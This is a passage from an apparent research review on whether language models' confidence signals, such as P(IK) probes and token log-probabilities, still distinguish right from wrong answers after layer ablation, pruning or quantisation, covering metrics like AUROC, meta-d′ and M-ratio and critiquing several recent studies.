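The remedy is to run the test twice on the same two groups, once with the damaged model's scores and once with the intact model's. Only an improvement over the intact model's scores suggests that the signal responded to the damage question by question. A researcher can also test whether scores fell further on flipped items than on the others. A signal that doesn't change then gets exactly 0.5, whatever the pattern of flips. This test can also mislead, because noise tends to lower the highest scores most, and those often belong to the answers that stay right.

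Real damage also turns some wrong answers into right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models whose accuracy barely changed often had many flips in both directions. In the example, accuracy would also be 20% if 550 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Those 50 allow a second test, because a signal that follows the damaged model's processing should be higher for them than for the answers that stay wrong.

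Some flips are not caused by the damage. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those that occur anyway when they change the software engine, restart it or change the batch size. Random sampling of answers adds many more flips. If the intact model gets a question right 47% of the time, one run before the damage and one after will often disagree by chance. With repeated sampling, it is better to compare the fall in each question's success rate with the fall in its score.

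Marking errors can also produce false flips. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an automatic marker that often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. A human check of 1,200 of its decisions found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of four dropped to third place. If ablation makes a model wordier, the same fault would label correct answers as flipped, and a confidence signal that rightly stayed high on them would appear to have failed.

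### How much survived?

Accuracy and AUROC have different chance levels, so comparing their raw falls is misleading. A common correction is to compute the share of above-chance performance that remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{damaged score} - \text{chance}}{\text{intact score} - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose accuracy on four-choice questions falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Chance is 0.25, so retention is 0.05/0.45, or 11%. If the probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65, its retention is 0.15/0.30, or 50%, because chance is 0.50. These percentages don't necessarily mean that confidence survived the damage more than four times as well as the task did.

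That conclusion does not follow, because accuracy is a share of questions and AUROC is a share of right-wrong pairs. The two need not fall by the same percentage, even if the confidence signal is perfect. Suppose the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options. At an accuracy of 0.70, it knows 60% of the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. At 0.30, it knows just under 7%. A perfect confidence signal would always be high when the model knows the answer and low when it guesses. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) points out that even an ideal observer cannot predict which guesses will be right. The perfect signal therefore has an AUROC of 0.93 in the intact model and only 0.61 in the damaged one. Its retention is 26%, compared with 11% for accuracy.

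An AUROC of 0.65 is above this limit of 0.61. Unless the difference is sampling error, the damaged model must have partial knowledge, such as enough to rule out one option. Since even a perfect signal would lose most of its above-chance AUROC here, 50% retention is hard to interpret without a model of how the task and the signal are related.

Studies of human confidence have the same problem of scale. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures by corrupting a small share of people's confidence ratings and recording how far each measure fell. To make the falls comparable, it divided each one by the standard deviation of that measure across subsets of the uncorrupted data. On this scale, with 1,000 questions, the fall in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.30 is about 28 standard deviations, and the fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.65 is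 about 11. These figures show how easy each fall is to detect, but they grow with the number of questions and do not show what share of either ability is gone.

### Correcting for task performance with meta-d′

AUROC tends to fall when a task becomes harder, even if the model is just as good at judging its own answers. Psychologists therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity (discrimination) from metacognitive efficiency (sensitivity relative to task performance). Fleming and Lau set out the distinction in *How to measure metacognition* (2014). The standard measure of efficiency comes from signal detection theory and applies to tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a statement is true or false.

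The theory assumes that each statement produces an amount of internal evidence, and that this evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false statements but a different mean. The model answers "true" when the evidence exceeds some threshold. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

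The hit rate is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. d′ is $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the hit rate is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, d′ is 2.0. If damage changes the rates to 0.60 and 0.40, d′ falls to 0.5.

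An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the threshold. Given d′ and the threshold, the theory then predicts how well confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher actually observed. The M-ratio compares the two:

$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

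A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) reports a simulation in which adding noise to the confidence ratings, but not to the decisions, lowered the ratio to about 0.64. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information that the decision did not use. After an ablation, this could mean that the confidence signal bypasses the damage, but general information about how hard the question is could also push the ratio above 1.

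If damage lowers d′ from 2.0 to 0.5 and meta-d′ from 1.6 to 0.4, the M-ratio is 0.8 both times. AUROC would fall sharply, but only because task performance fell. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found a similar pattern in undamaged models. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. AUROC rose and fell with d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), although the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. In one comparison across both models and tasks, Mistral had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek but a lower AUROC. Servajean and Servajean stress that their measurements do not show whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

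The correction is imperfect. Rahnev found that M-ratio depends far less on task difficulty than AUROC does, but is usually a little higher on harder tasks. A small rise in M-ratio after mild damage is therefore expected and is not evidence of better monitoring.

It also does not work for open-ended questions such as trivia. As Cacioli explains, the model doesn't choose between two responses, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to compute d′. Using right and wrong answers in place of the two kinds of stimulus makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of counts, which forces their ratio close to 1. Cacioli instead divides the mutual information between correctness and confidence by the entropy of correctness:

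$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The result is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for four models of seven to nine billion parameters on TriviaQA. Small samples inflate the estimate, so Cacioli repeatedly shuffled the confidence scores among the questions and subtracted the average estimate that shuffling produced.

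Neither M-ratio nor this information measure replaces the flipped-item test. Over all the questions, either measure can be high because the signal detects errors that the intact model already made.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Most of these measures become unreliable when a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is undefined at 0% or 100% accuracy. Near those extremes it can be calculated, but only very imprecisely. If the test set has 10 right answers and 190 wrong ones, an observed AUROC of 0.61 has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.80. With an interval that wide, the signal could be useless or as good as it was in the intact model from the earlier example.

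d′ fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to each count to avoid this, but then the result depends on the size of the test. For a model that recognises every true statement, the corrected value of $z$ is 2.3 if there are 50 such statements and 3.1 if there are 500. Meta-d′ has the same problem when, for example, a confidence rating never occurs with a wrong answer. Fleming warns that such corrections can bias meta-d′ when there are few trials.

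M-ratio is least reliable near chance, because it divides meta-d′ by d′, which is close to zero there. If meta-d′ is 0.4 with a margin of error of 0.3, and d′ is 0.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. In the intact model, where meta-d′ was 1.6 and d′ was 2.0, the same margin gives a range of only 0.65 to 0.95. If the estimate of d′ is slightly negative, the ratio may be negative too. Guggenmos simulated pairs of test sessions with 400 to 600 trials each. The correlation between people's M-ratios in the two sessions was about 0.8 when they got 80% of the trials right, but only about 0.4 when they got 60% right. In the same simulations, M-ratio fell towards zero as performance approached chance, even though the noise in people's confidence was constant. A low M-ratio in a badly damaged model is therefore weak evidence that its monitoring has failed. Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes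 the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that changing a model's numerical precision changed the ranking of subject areas by M-ratio but not by AUROC, and some of the paper's d′ values were below 0.5.

Accuracy can hide changes when it is near 0% or 100%. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got none of 200 addition problems right before any ablation, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where a large loss of confidence in the right word might not have changed any answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases. It averaged −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for copying, or probabilities of about 0.0006 and 0.44. Log-probability solves the problem for task performance, but testing a confidence signal still requires a fair number of both right and wrong answers.

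### What a report should contain

The report should begin with how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, went from right to wrong, and went from wrong to right. It should then give the mean score next to accuracy, a measure of calibration, and the AUROC for both the intact and the damaged model's answers, each for a frozen and a refitted probe. It should also give the flipped-item AUROC next to the AUROC of the intact model's scores on the same items. For two-choice tasks, M-ratio is also useful if d′ is well above zero.

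One level of damage is not enough, so the table extends the 1,000-question example to other levels. At each level, the scores never change and flips are independent of the score. The last column includes the approximate margin for a 95% interval.

| Accuracy | Still right | Flipped | Mean confidence minus accuracy | AUROC, damaged model's answers | Flipped-item AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (intact) | 700 | 0 | 0 points | 0.80 | undefined |
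| 0.60 | 600 | 100 | 10 points | 0.73 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 300 | 30 points | 0.65 | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 500 | 50 points | 0.61 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 650 | 65 points | 0.59 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |

The AUROC over all questions falls smoothly along with accuracy because the labels change, even though the confidence signal stays constant. On a graph, the damage would appear to be gradually degrading both the task and the signal. Researchers can compute this curve for their own data by pairing the intact model's confidence scores with the damaged model's answers at each level of damage. They can say that the real signal responded to the damage only if its AUROC differs from that curve.

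To get confidence intervals, researchers can resample the questions with replacement and recompute every measure each time. Huang and Cacioli both used 2,000 resamples. Researchers should keep each question's results from the intact and damaged models together, because the comparison is between two runs on the same question. Resampling questions does not capture the variation from randomly choosing which heads or layers to remove, so they should also report how much the results vary across repeated random ablations.

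A non-significant difference is not enough to show that a signal survived unchanged or fell to chance. Servajean and Servajean decided in advance to treat a difference in AUROC as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lay within 0.05 of zero, and they collected at least 10,000 trials per estimate. With that 0.05 margin, 1,000 questions are barely enough to show that a flipped-item AUROC is at chance, and only when accuracy is 0.40 or 0.20. There are too few flipped items when accuracy is 0.60, and too few answers that are still right when it is 0.05.

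## What happens to confidence when layers are removed

Teplica and colleagues tested the shared circuits hypothesis, their name for the idea that the same circuits produce both a model's answers and its information about uncertainty. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. The alternative is that confidence has its own circuits, which either clean up messy signals from the question-answering circuits or calculate uncertainty independently. If a model computed its confidence separately from its answers, a researcher should be able to destroy the answers and leave the confidence intact.

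A confidence circuit could keep working after the model loses its ability to answer only if it were independent of the question-answering circuits. A circuit that cleans up signals from those circuits would lose its input and fail with them. A joint fall in accuracy and confidence is therefore evidence against an independent confidence circuit, but not against a dependent one. To find a dependent circuit, a researcher would look for layers whose removal degrades the confidence signal but not the answers.

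The eight models were Llama 2 7B and 13B (each in a base and a chat version), two versions of Llama 3 8B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The five datasets mostly test factual recall. TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CounterFact have open-ended questions, and MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice. The intact models' accuracy ranged from 29% to 91%.

### Erasing the subject of a question

Causal tracing, the most detailed test in the paper, damages the input instead of the layers and uses three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a question such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" In the corrupted run, zeros replace the input vectors of "Google Street View", so the input no longer shows what the question is about. The restored run repeats the corrupted run with a single hidden state from the clean run put back, at one layer and one token. If this brings the answer back,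 the information needed for the answer passes through that location.

Let $m$ be the probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer, and $p$ the output of the P(IK) probe. Under the shared circuits hypothesis, restoring location $\ell$ should bring both back by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\hat{m}_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

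For example, suppose corruption lowers $m$ from 0.80 to 0.10 and $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25. If restoring one hidden state raises $p$ to 0.50, halfway back, the formula predicts that $m$ will also recover halfway, to 0.45.

Teplica and colleagues ran this test on 100 CounterFact questions per model, excluding questions where the clean run gave the right token a probability of 5% or less. The formula usually explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$ between locations ($R^2$ above 0.6). To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the locations 1,000 times for each question. The real fit was better than the shuffled ones at p < 0.05 in 403 of 414 model-question pairs.

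When the interventions affected the answer and the probe differently, they generally affected the probe more, although this depended somewhat on the model's architecture. If the confidence signal had survived, the answer should have been affected more. One exception was the Street View question, where restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the right answer, also "Google", even less likely than in the corrupted run. The same often happened when the answer appeared in the question, perhaps because the model has components that stop it from copying words from the question. The paper also reports that confidence and answer information often reach the last token through attention heads in different layers. Those layers would be a good place to look for a circuit that handles confidence alone.

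Causal tracing is only indirect evidence about damaged models, because every layer still works in the corrupted run and low confidence is the right response to a question whose subject is missing. The test shows that the two kinds of information mostly pass through the same parts of the model, but not what the probe does when layers stop working.

### Zeroing one layer at a time

The second test does damage the layers. Teplica and colleagues zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time, let the model answer in full, and averaged accuracy $m$ and probe output $p$ over the questions. They then predicted the loss of accuracy from the change in the probe:

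$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat{m}_{\text{ablated}}(\ell) = \left|\,p_{\text{ablated}}(\ell) - p_{\text{clean}}\,\right|$$

Suppose accuracy and mean probe output are both 0.65 in the intact model. If zeroing a layer lowers the probe's mean to 0.30, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.30. If zeroing a layer raises the mean by 0.20, to 0.85, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.20, to 0.45. The formula uses only the size of the change because severe damage can also raise the probe's output.

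Both cases are evidence for shared circuits, because the same layer affected both accuracy and the probe. However, a user could detect the damage from the probe only in the first case.

There were 38 combinations of model and dataset, counting ARC's two sets of questions separately and excluding two runs skipped to save computing time. The prediction did better than shuffled layers in 36 of them (p < 0.05). The fit varied widely across combinations. The paper reports a median $R^2$ of 0.33, but the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.5. It also reports 31 cases with p < 0.0001, while the appendix lists 22.

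| Model and dataset | Probe's balanced accuracy, intact model | $R^2$ after ablation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.93 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC (Mercury) | 0.50 | 0.84 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 2 7B, WebQuestions | 0.67 | 0.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC (Other) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.137 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, WebQuestions | 0.72 | −0.81 | < 0.0001 |

A negative $R^2$ means that the formula did worse than predicting the average accuracy for every layer. Six of the 38 cases were negative, and all six still passed the significance test because shuffling the layers made the predictions even worse. The 36 significant results therefore show that accuracy and the probe's output tend to change when the same layers are removed, though not necessarily by the same amount. On WebQuestions, Llama 2 13B Chat starts with an accuracy of only 0.45, so accuracy cannot fall by more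 than that, whereas the probe's output could rise by more than half. This may partly explain the poor fit.

Teplica and colleagues also tested a simpler prediction, that accuracy after ablation equals the probe's mean output, $\hat{m}_{\text{ablated}} = p_{\text{ablated}}$. This prediction takes direction into account, so it is closer to what a user of the probe needs. It beat shuffled layers in 27 of the 38 cases, and they conclude that the probe often remains calibrated on average after an ablation. But the test is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because a model passes if the layers whose removal leaves accuracy low also tend to leave the probe's output low, even if the two numbers are far apart.

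One interpretation in the paper is that a component contributes to the confidence signal if and only if it can also contribute information about the answer. A less interesting possibility, which the paper partly acknowledges, is that zeroing some early or late MLP layers breaks the model's language altogether. If a model had 32 MLP layers, and removing either of two layers ruined both the text and the probe's output while removing any of the other 30 had no effect, the formula would fit very well. Only one in 496 random shuffles would put the two damaging layers back in those positions, so the result would have a p-value of about 0.002. But the experiment would only have found two layers that both the text and the probe depend on. The paper shuffles attention and MLP layers separately, which does not help here.

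The main experiments also provide little evidence about tasks other than recall. In an appendix, Teplica and colleagues repeat the single-layer test on two- to four-digit arithmetic with four models. The result is significant in 11 of 12 cases, with $R^2$ between −0.70 and 0.84. This suggests the pattern is not limited to trivia, but the arithmetic problems are still one-step problems with short answers.

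### Zeroing a fifth of the layers at random

Removing a single layer often has little effect on a large model, so the third test used COAR, the regression on random ablations. In each of 2,000 trials per model and dataset, every attention and MLP layer had a 20% chance of being zeroed. Llama 2 7B has 64 of these layers, so a typical trial zeroed about 13. Two regressions then estimated each layer's effect on accuracy and on the probe's output.

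The two sets of estimates were significantly correlated in 31 of 32 cases, and the exception fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The correlations were moderate at best. The two sets shared 6% to 30% of their variation in the 7B and 8B Llama models ($R^2$ of 0.06 to 0.30), and 18% to 53% in Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2. Noise probably accounts for some of the mismatch. The regression explained at most 22% of the variation in accuracy in all but one case, and the correlation between such noisy estimates understates their real overlap.

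Even a perfect match would only show that confidence and accuracy depend on the same layers, since different parts of a layer could support each. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the layers with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into thousands of separate features. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of its answer probabilities. They found 700 features that were more active when the model was uncertain, 255 that were more active when it was wrong, and only 102 that responded to both.

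This looks like evidence for largely separate mechanisms, but the counts depend heavily on the cutoff between confident and uncertain. The original comparison used only the most and least confident quarters of the questions. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median instead, the group that responded to both grew 4.6-fold. So their results do not refute the shared circuits hypothesis, though they are a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from shared layers.

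### What the averages leave out

The ablation tests make it unlikely that confidence generally survives when accuracy is destroyed. The layers that matter for accuracy tend to matter for confidence too, and the probe's output often falls along with accuracy. The tests don't show whether the probe can still distinguish a damaged model's right answers from its wrong ones, because Teplica and colleagues averaged over all the questions before making any comparisons.

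A signal could pass every one of these ablation tests without any information about individual questions, as long as its average fell along with accuracy. The ARC (Mercury) result for Llama 2 13B in the table comes close to this. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's success rates on right and wrong answers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.50 on the intact model, but the ablation formula had one of its best fits there, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. The probe may have ranked the questions better than its score suggests, because balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff between "right" and "wrong". Still, a good fit in the ablation test does not require a probe that is good at spotting errors.

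Activations can also contain evidence of the damage itself. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of language models and trained linear probes to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. The probes were right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. A P(IK) probe is trained differently, but its output could also shift because the hidden state is abnormal, regardless of the question.

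Causal tracing treats each question separately, but it does not fill the gap. It compares locations within one question, and it leaves out questions for which the model gave the right answer almost no probability. Those are the questions where it would be most useful to know whether confidence was low.

### Withholding layers from the probe

Some papers use "ablation" to mean removing heads or layers from the probe's input while leaving the model unchanged. The model still gives the same answers, so in these papers a result such as "the signal remains after removing 50 heads" does not show that the signal survives damage to the model.

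van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, provides a clear example. The probe uses one number per attention head, which measures how concentrated the head's attention is. If a head spreads weights $P$ over $T$ tokens, the number is

$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights. It is 0 when the head attends to all tokens equally. With eight tokens, it reaches its maximum of $\log 8$, or about 2.08, when all the attention is on one of them. A logistic probe takes the average for each head over the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk then removed parts of the input.

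| Removed from the probe's input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.858 |
| 5 most heavily weighted heads | 0.857 |
| 10 most heavily weighted heads | 0.853 |
| 20 most heavily weighted heads | 0.862 |
| 50 most heavily weighted heads | 0.872 |
| Early layers | 0.849 |
| Middle layers | 0.844 |
| Late layers | 0.862 |

None of the removals made much difference. The apparent gain from dropping 50 heads is probably not meaningful, since the paper's main results give an AUROC of 0.835 for the same model and dataset, and the gap between that figure and the table's is larger than any change within the table. The experiment shows that many heads carry overlapping information about whether the answer is right, so the probe can do without the ones it relied on most.

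*Shared Doubt* ran a similar test on the layers that its probe reads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For three adjacent layers at a time, it either set their weights in the probe to zero or swapped their contribution to the score with that from another question. The probe did worst without the middle layers, and sometimes did better without late layers in languages it had not been trained on. A second probe that weighted every layer equally performed about as well and also depended most on the middle layers. The paper concludes that a probe can recover the confidence signal in several ways, but cautions that this does not mean the signal is spread evenly across layers.

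The residual stream explains much of this redundancy, because it makes neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. Suppose layer 10 computes a confidence signal and the residual stream carries it through layers 11 to 20. A probe that reads all of these layers could lose any one of them from its input with little loss of accuracy, because the others hold copies of the signal. But zeroing layer 10 inside the model would remove the signal from every later layer.

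Probes that read gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parts, can make the redundancy look greater than it is. *Grad Detect* (2026) reports that a gradient-based detector kept 96–97% of its accuracy across eleven models when it used only the first five layers, and 98–99% with only the last five. But gradients are calculated backwards from the output, so those at early layers also depend on later ones, and a detector confined to the first five layers still uses information from the whole network. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance, which makes the losses look smaller than they are.

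A signal found in many layers can still depend on a single direction. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found usable information in a band of neighbouring layers in three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Nearly all of it lay along one direction, the average difference between correct and hallucinated examples, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. In Jiang's small networks, by contrast, a new probe recovered the information after one direction was removed. The difference may come from the task, since Lee and colleagues limit their claim to a controlled set-up with paired examples.

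Researchers have to intervene while a model runs to find out whether the model itself has a backup route for confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested stated confidence by replacing the hidden state at the newline after the answer with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. They did the same at the position where the model states its rating. Both replacements only partly disrupted the ratings, and the same change one token after the newline had no effect. The researchers suggest that other layers still supplied the information or that another pathway compensated. This is evidence of redundancy in the model's own processing, but the experiment never damaged the model's ability to answer the question.

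### Discrimination after heavy ablation

Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no study that heavily ablates a language model and then measures how well a confidence signal separates its remaining right answers from its errors. Several come close, but each lacks part of the experiment.

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) zero attention heads and then measure confidence. They want to reduce overconfidence without reducing accuracy, so they usually remove only six to eight heads, and they evaluate calibration instead of discrimination. Ferrara does report AUROCs after interventions on language models, but these measure whether a model can detect that its computation has changed, not whether its answer is right.

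*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) tests a correctness probe on answers that are mostly wrong because of random sampling, with no model components removed. On medical exam questions, sampling left accuracy at 0.18 and 0.12, below chance, and the probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.24. Some of that fall would occur even with a perfect signal, because sampling leaves which answers are right partly to luck. On two other datasets, AUROC changed by at most 0.05.

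*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) is the closest match in design, but it studies purpose-built agents instead of language models. Its agents have a workspace, through which information passes, and a separate self-model that produces confidence. Removing the self-model left task accuracy intact but cut the AUROC from 0.92 to exactly 0.50 in all 20 repetitions. This is expected because confidence became constant without the self-model, and a constant score always gives 0.50. In the more relevant test, which shut down the workspace, confidence fell to chance level even though the self-model was still running. In these agents, at least, a separate confidence module could not keep working without its input.

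Much of the missing experiment on language models could reuse the existing set-up. Teplica and colleagues released their code, and their method already produces a success rate and a probe output for each question before averaging. One combination of model and dataset took them about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The main obstacle is sample size. They report a standard error below 0.032 for each layer's results, which is about what 250 questions would give. If a damaged model got 20% of 250 questions right, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09, so a new study would need at least about a thousand questions for each ablation.

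## What happens to confidence in compressed and otherwise degraded models

Engineers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example by deleting parts of the network (pruning) or rounding its weights to fewer bits (quantisation). Several researchers have measured confidence in compressed models, mostly after milder damage than an ablation experiment would cause. Others have left the model intact and corrupted the questions. The results can seem to conflict because some studies measure the average level of confidence, while others measure whether confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

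### Average confidence after pruning

Deleting an attention layer has the same effect as zeroing its output. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 16 attention layers, one after another, from five models with 32 or 36 layers: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and Qwen-3 in 4B and 8B versions. They began with the layers that changed their input least, which were mostly late ones. They tested the models on eight datasets, including science questions, yes/no questions and sentiment classification. They used the probability a model gave to its chosen answer as its confidence, and measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE).

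Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six points. Removing 16 lowered it further, and Llama-3 8B's accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Calibration got worse in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

ECE does not directly show whether confidence fell, but average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, which is very probably the case on the two hardest question sets, where the errors are large.

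| Intact → 16 layers removed | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ARC Challenge | 0.434 → 0.365 | 0.366 → 0.436 | 0.800 → 0.801 |
| Llama-2 7B, OpenBookQA | 0.314 → 0.268 | 0.477 → 0.524 | 0.791 → 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC Challenge | 0.504 → 0.373 | 0.313 → 0.413 | 0.817 → 0.786 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenBookQA | 0.326 → 0.252 | 0.466 → 0.529 | 0.792 → 0.781 |

On this reading, Llama-2's average confidence stayed at about 0.80 while its accuracy fell by five to seven points. Mistral's accuracy on OpenBookQA ended at chance (0.25), with an average confidence of about 0.78. Confidence survived here only in that its level did not change, so it did not show that the model had got worse.

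Tropeano and colleagues did not remove MLP layers, because earlier work had shown that removing even four of them cut Mistral's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from over 0.6 to less than 0.3. They saw no point in evaluating explanations of such unreliable answers. That is sensible for a study of compression, but it leaves out the severe damage that would test confidence hardest.

### Calibration can improve as the model gets worse

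On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.69 after 15 removals, but its ECE also fell, from 0.029 to 0.018. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.022 over the first 13 removals, while its accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.73. After 16 removals, Mistral's accuracy was 0.50 and its ECE had risen to 0.220.

The low calibration errors don't establish that confidence adjusted to the damage. Mistral's figures are consistent with average confidence falling from about 0.91 to 0.72. They are equally consistent with the intact model being underconfident, at about 0.76, and average confidence then barely changing. In that case, accuracy fell past the level of confidence, and calibration looked best when the two were equal. The mean confidence at each step would distinguish these two cases.

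Calibration was also erratic. On TweetEval, where the model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral, Mistral's ECE was 0.195 in the intact model, 0.326 after nine removals and 0.009 after 13. Its accuracy was almost the same after nine removals as before any. Tropeano and colleagues found such swings on all the sentiment and yes/no datasets for at least some models, but much less often on multiple-choice questions. They suggest this is because confidence in a short label depends on one or two tokens, while noise partly averages out over longer answers.

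A rise in ECE doesn't always mean that damage has made a model overconfident. Removing one layer raised Llama-2's accuracy on film reviews from 0.62 to 0.78, and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.19. The most likely explanation is that the model's confidence did not rise with its accuracy. On another set of reviews, Llama-2's accuracy was 0.491 at almost every level of pruning, while ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.39. A constant score just below one half suggests that the model gave nearly every review the same label, so more pruning could not lower its accuracy further.

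### Overconfident failure bands

If a model's confidence falls later than its accuracy, the model will be confident but mostly wrong over some range of damage. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper on the ICML website, reports such ranges and calls them overconfident failure bands. It compares the effects of reducing a model's size, degrading part of its memory, cutting its reasoning short and quantising it. It also tests models that answer from supplied evidence.

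According to the abstract, the bands are narrow, and models with similar accuracy often differ greatly in calibration. Partial or outdated memory causes much more overconfidence than complete ignorance. A plausible reason is that a partial or outdated memory still makes one specific answer likely, while a model with no memory of a fact spreads its probability over many answers. The abstract includes no model names or figures, so readers can't tell from it how wide the bands are or how large the excess confidence is.

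An experiment that tests only a few levels of damage could easily miss a narrow band in which confidence stays high while accuracy falls. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 as damage increases, while average confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.65, 0.62 and 0.15. The gap between them is 0, 15, 32 and 5 points. An experimenter who tested only the heaviest damage would conclude that confidence collapses along with accuracy, while one who stopped when accuracy was 0.30 would conclude that confidence survives.

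The abstract concludes that the reliability of a model's confidence is partly separable from its capability. The results suggest that a model's level of confidence can diverge from its accuracy, but the bands are evidence against the idea that a monitor keeps working when the model is damaged.

They also suggest a better experiment, which is to compare two damaged models with the same accuracy, one that has completely lost some facts and one that has partly lost many. If confidence depended only on accuracy, the two models should have the same average confidence. If the model with partial losses were more confident, the cause would probably be what it retained of those facts.

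### Discrimination after quantisation

Quantisation to four bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight, before scaling. Cacioli summarises several earlier studies that found this kind of rounding shifts the level of confidence and increases calibration error. One found that recalibrating the quantised model can correct the shift.

Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits per weight with a version at about five bits. Both answered the same 3,000 trivia questions. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

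| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, about 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Quantisation changed AUROC by at most 0.04, so the confidence signal separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The M-ratio, which relates confidence to task performance, changed so much that arts went from the best-monitored subject to the worst when ranked by M-ratio. Anyone using only the M-ratio would conclude that quantisation had ruined the model's monitoring in arts, although AUROC there rose slightly.

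Cacioli attributes the reshuffling to changes in d′, the denominator of the M-ratio, which rose from 0.56 to 0.89 in arts and fell in the other subjects. The M-ratio is unreliable when d′ is this small, and it is unsuitable for open-ended questions such as trivia. The reshuffling is therefore weak evidence that quantisation changed how well the model judges its own answers.

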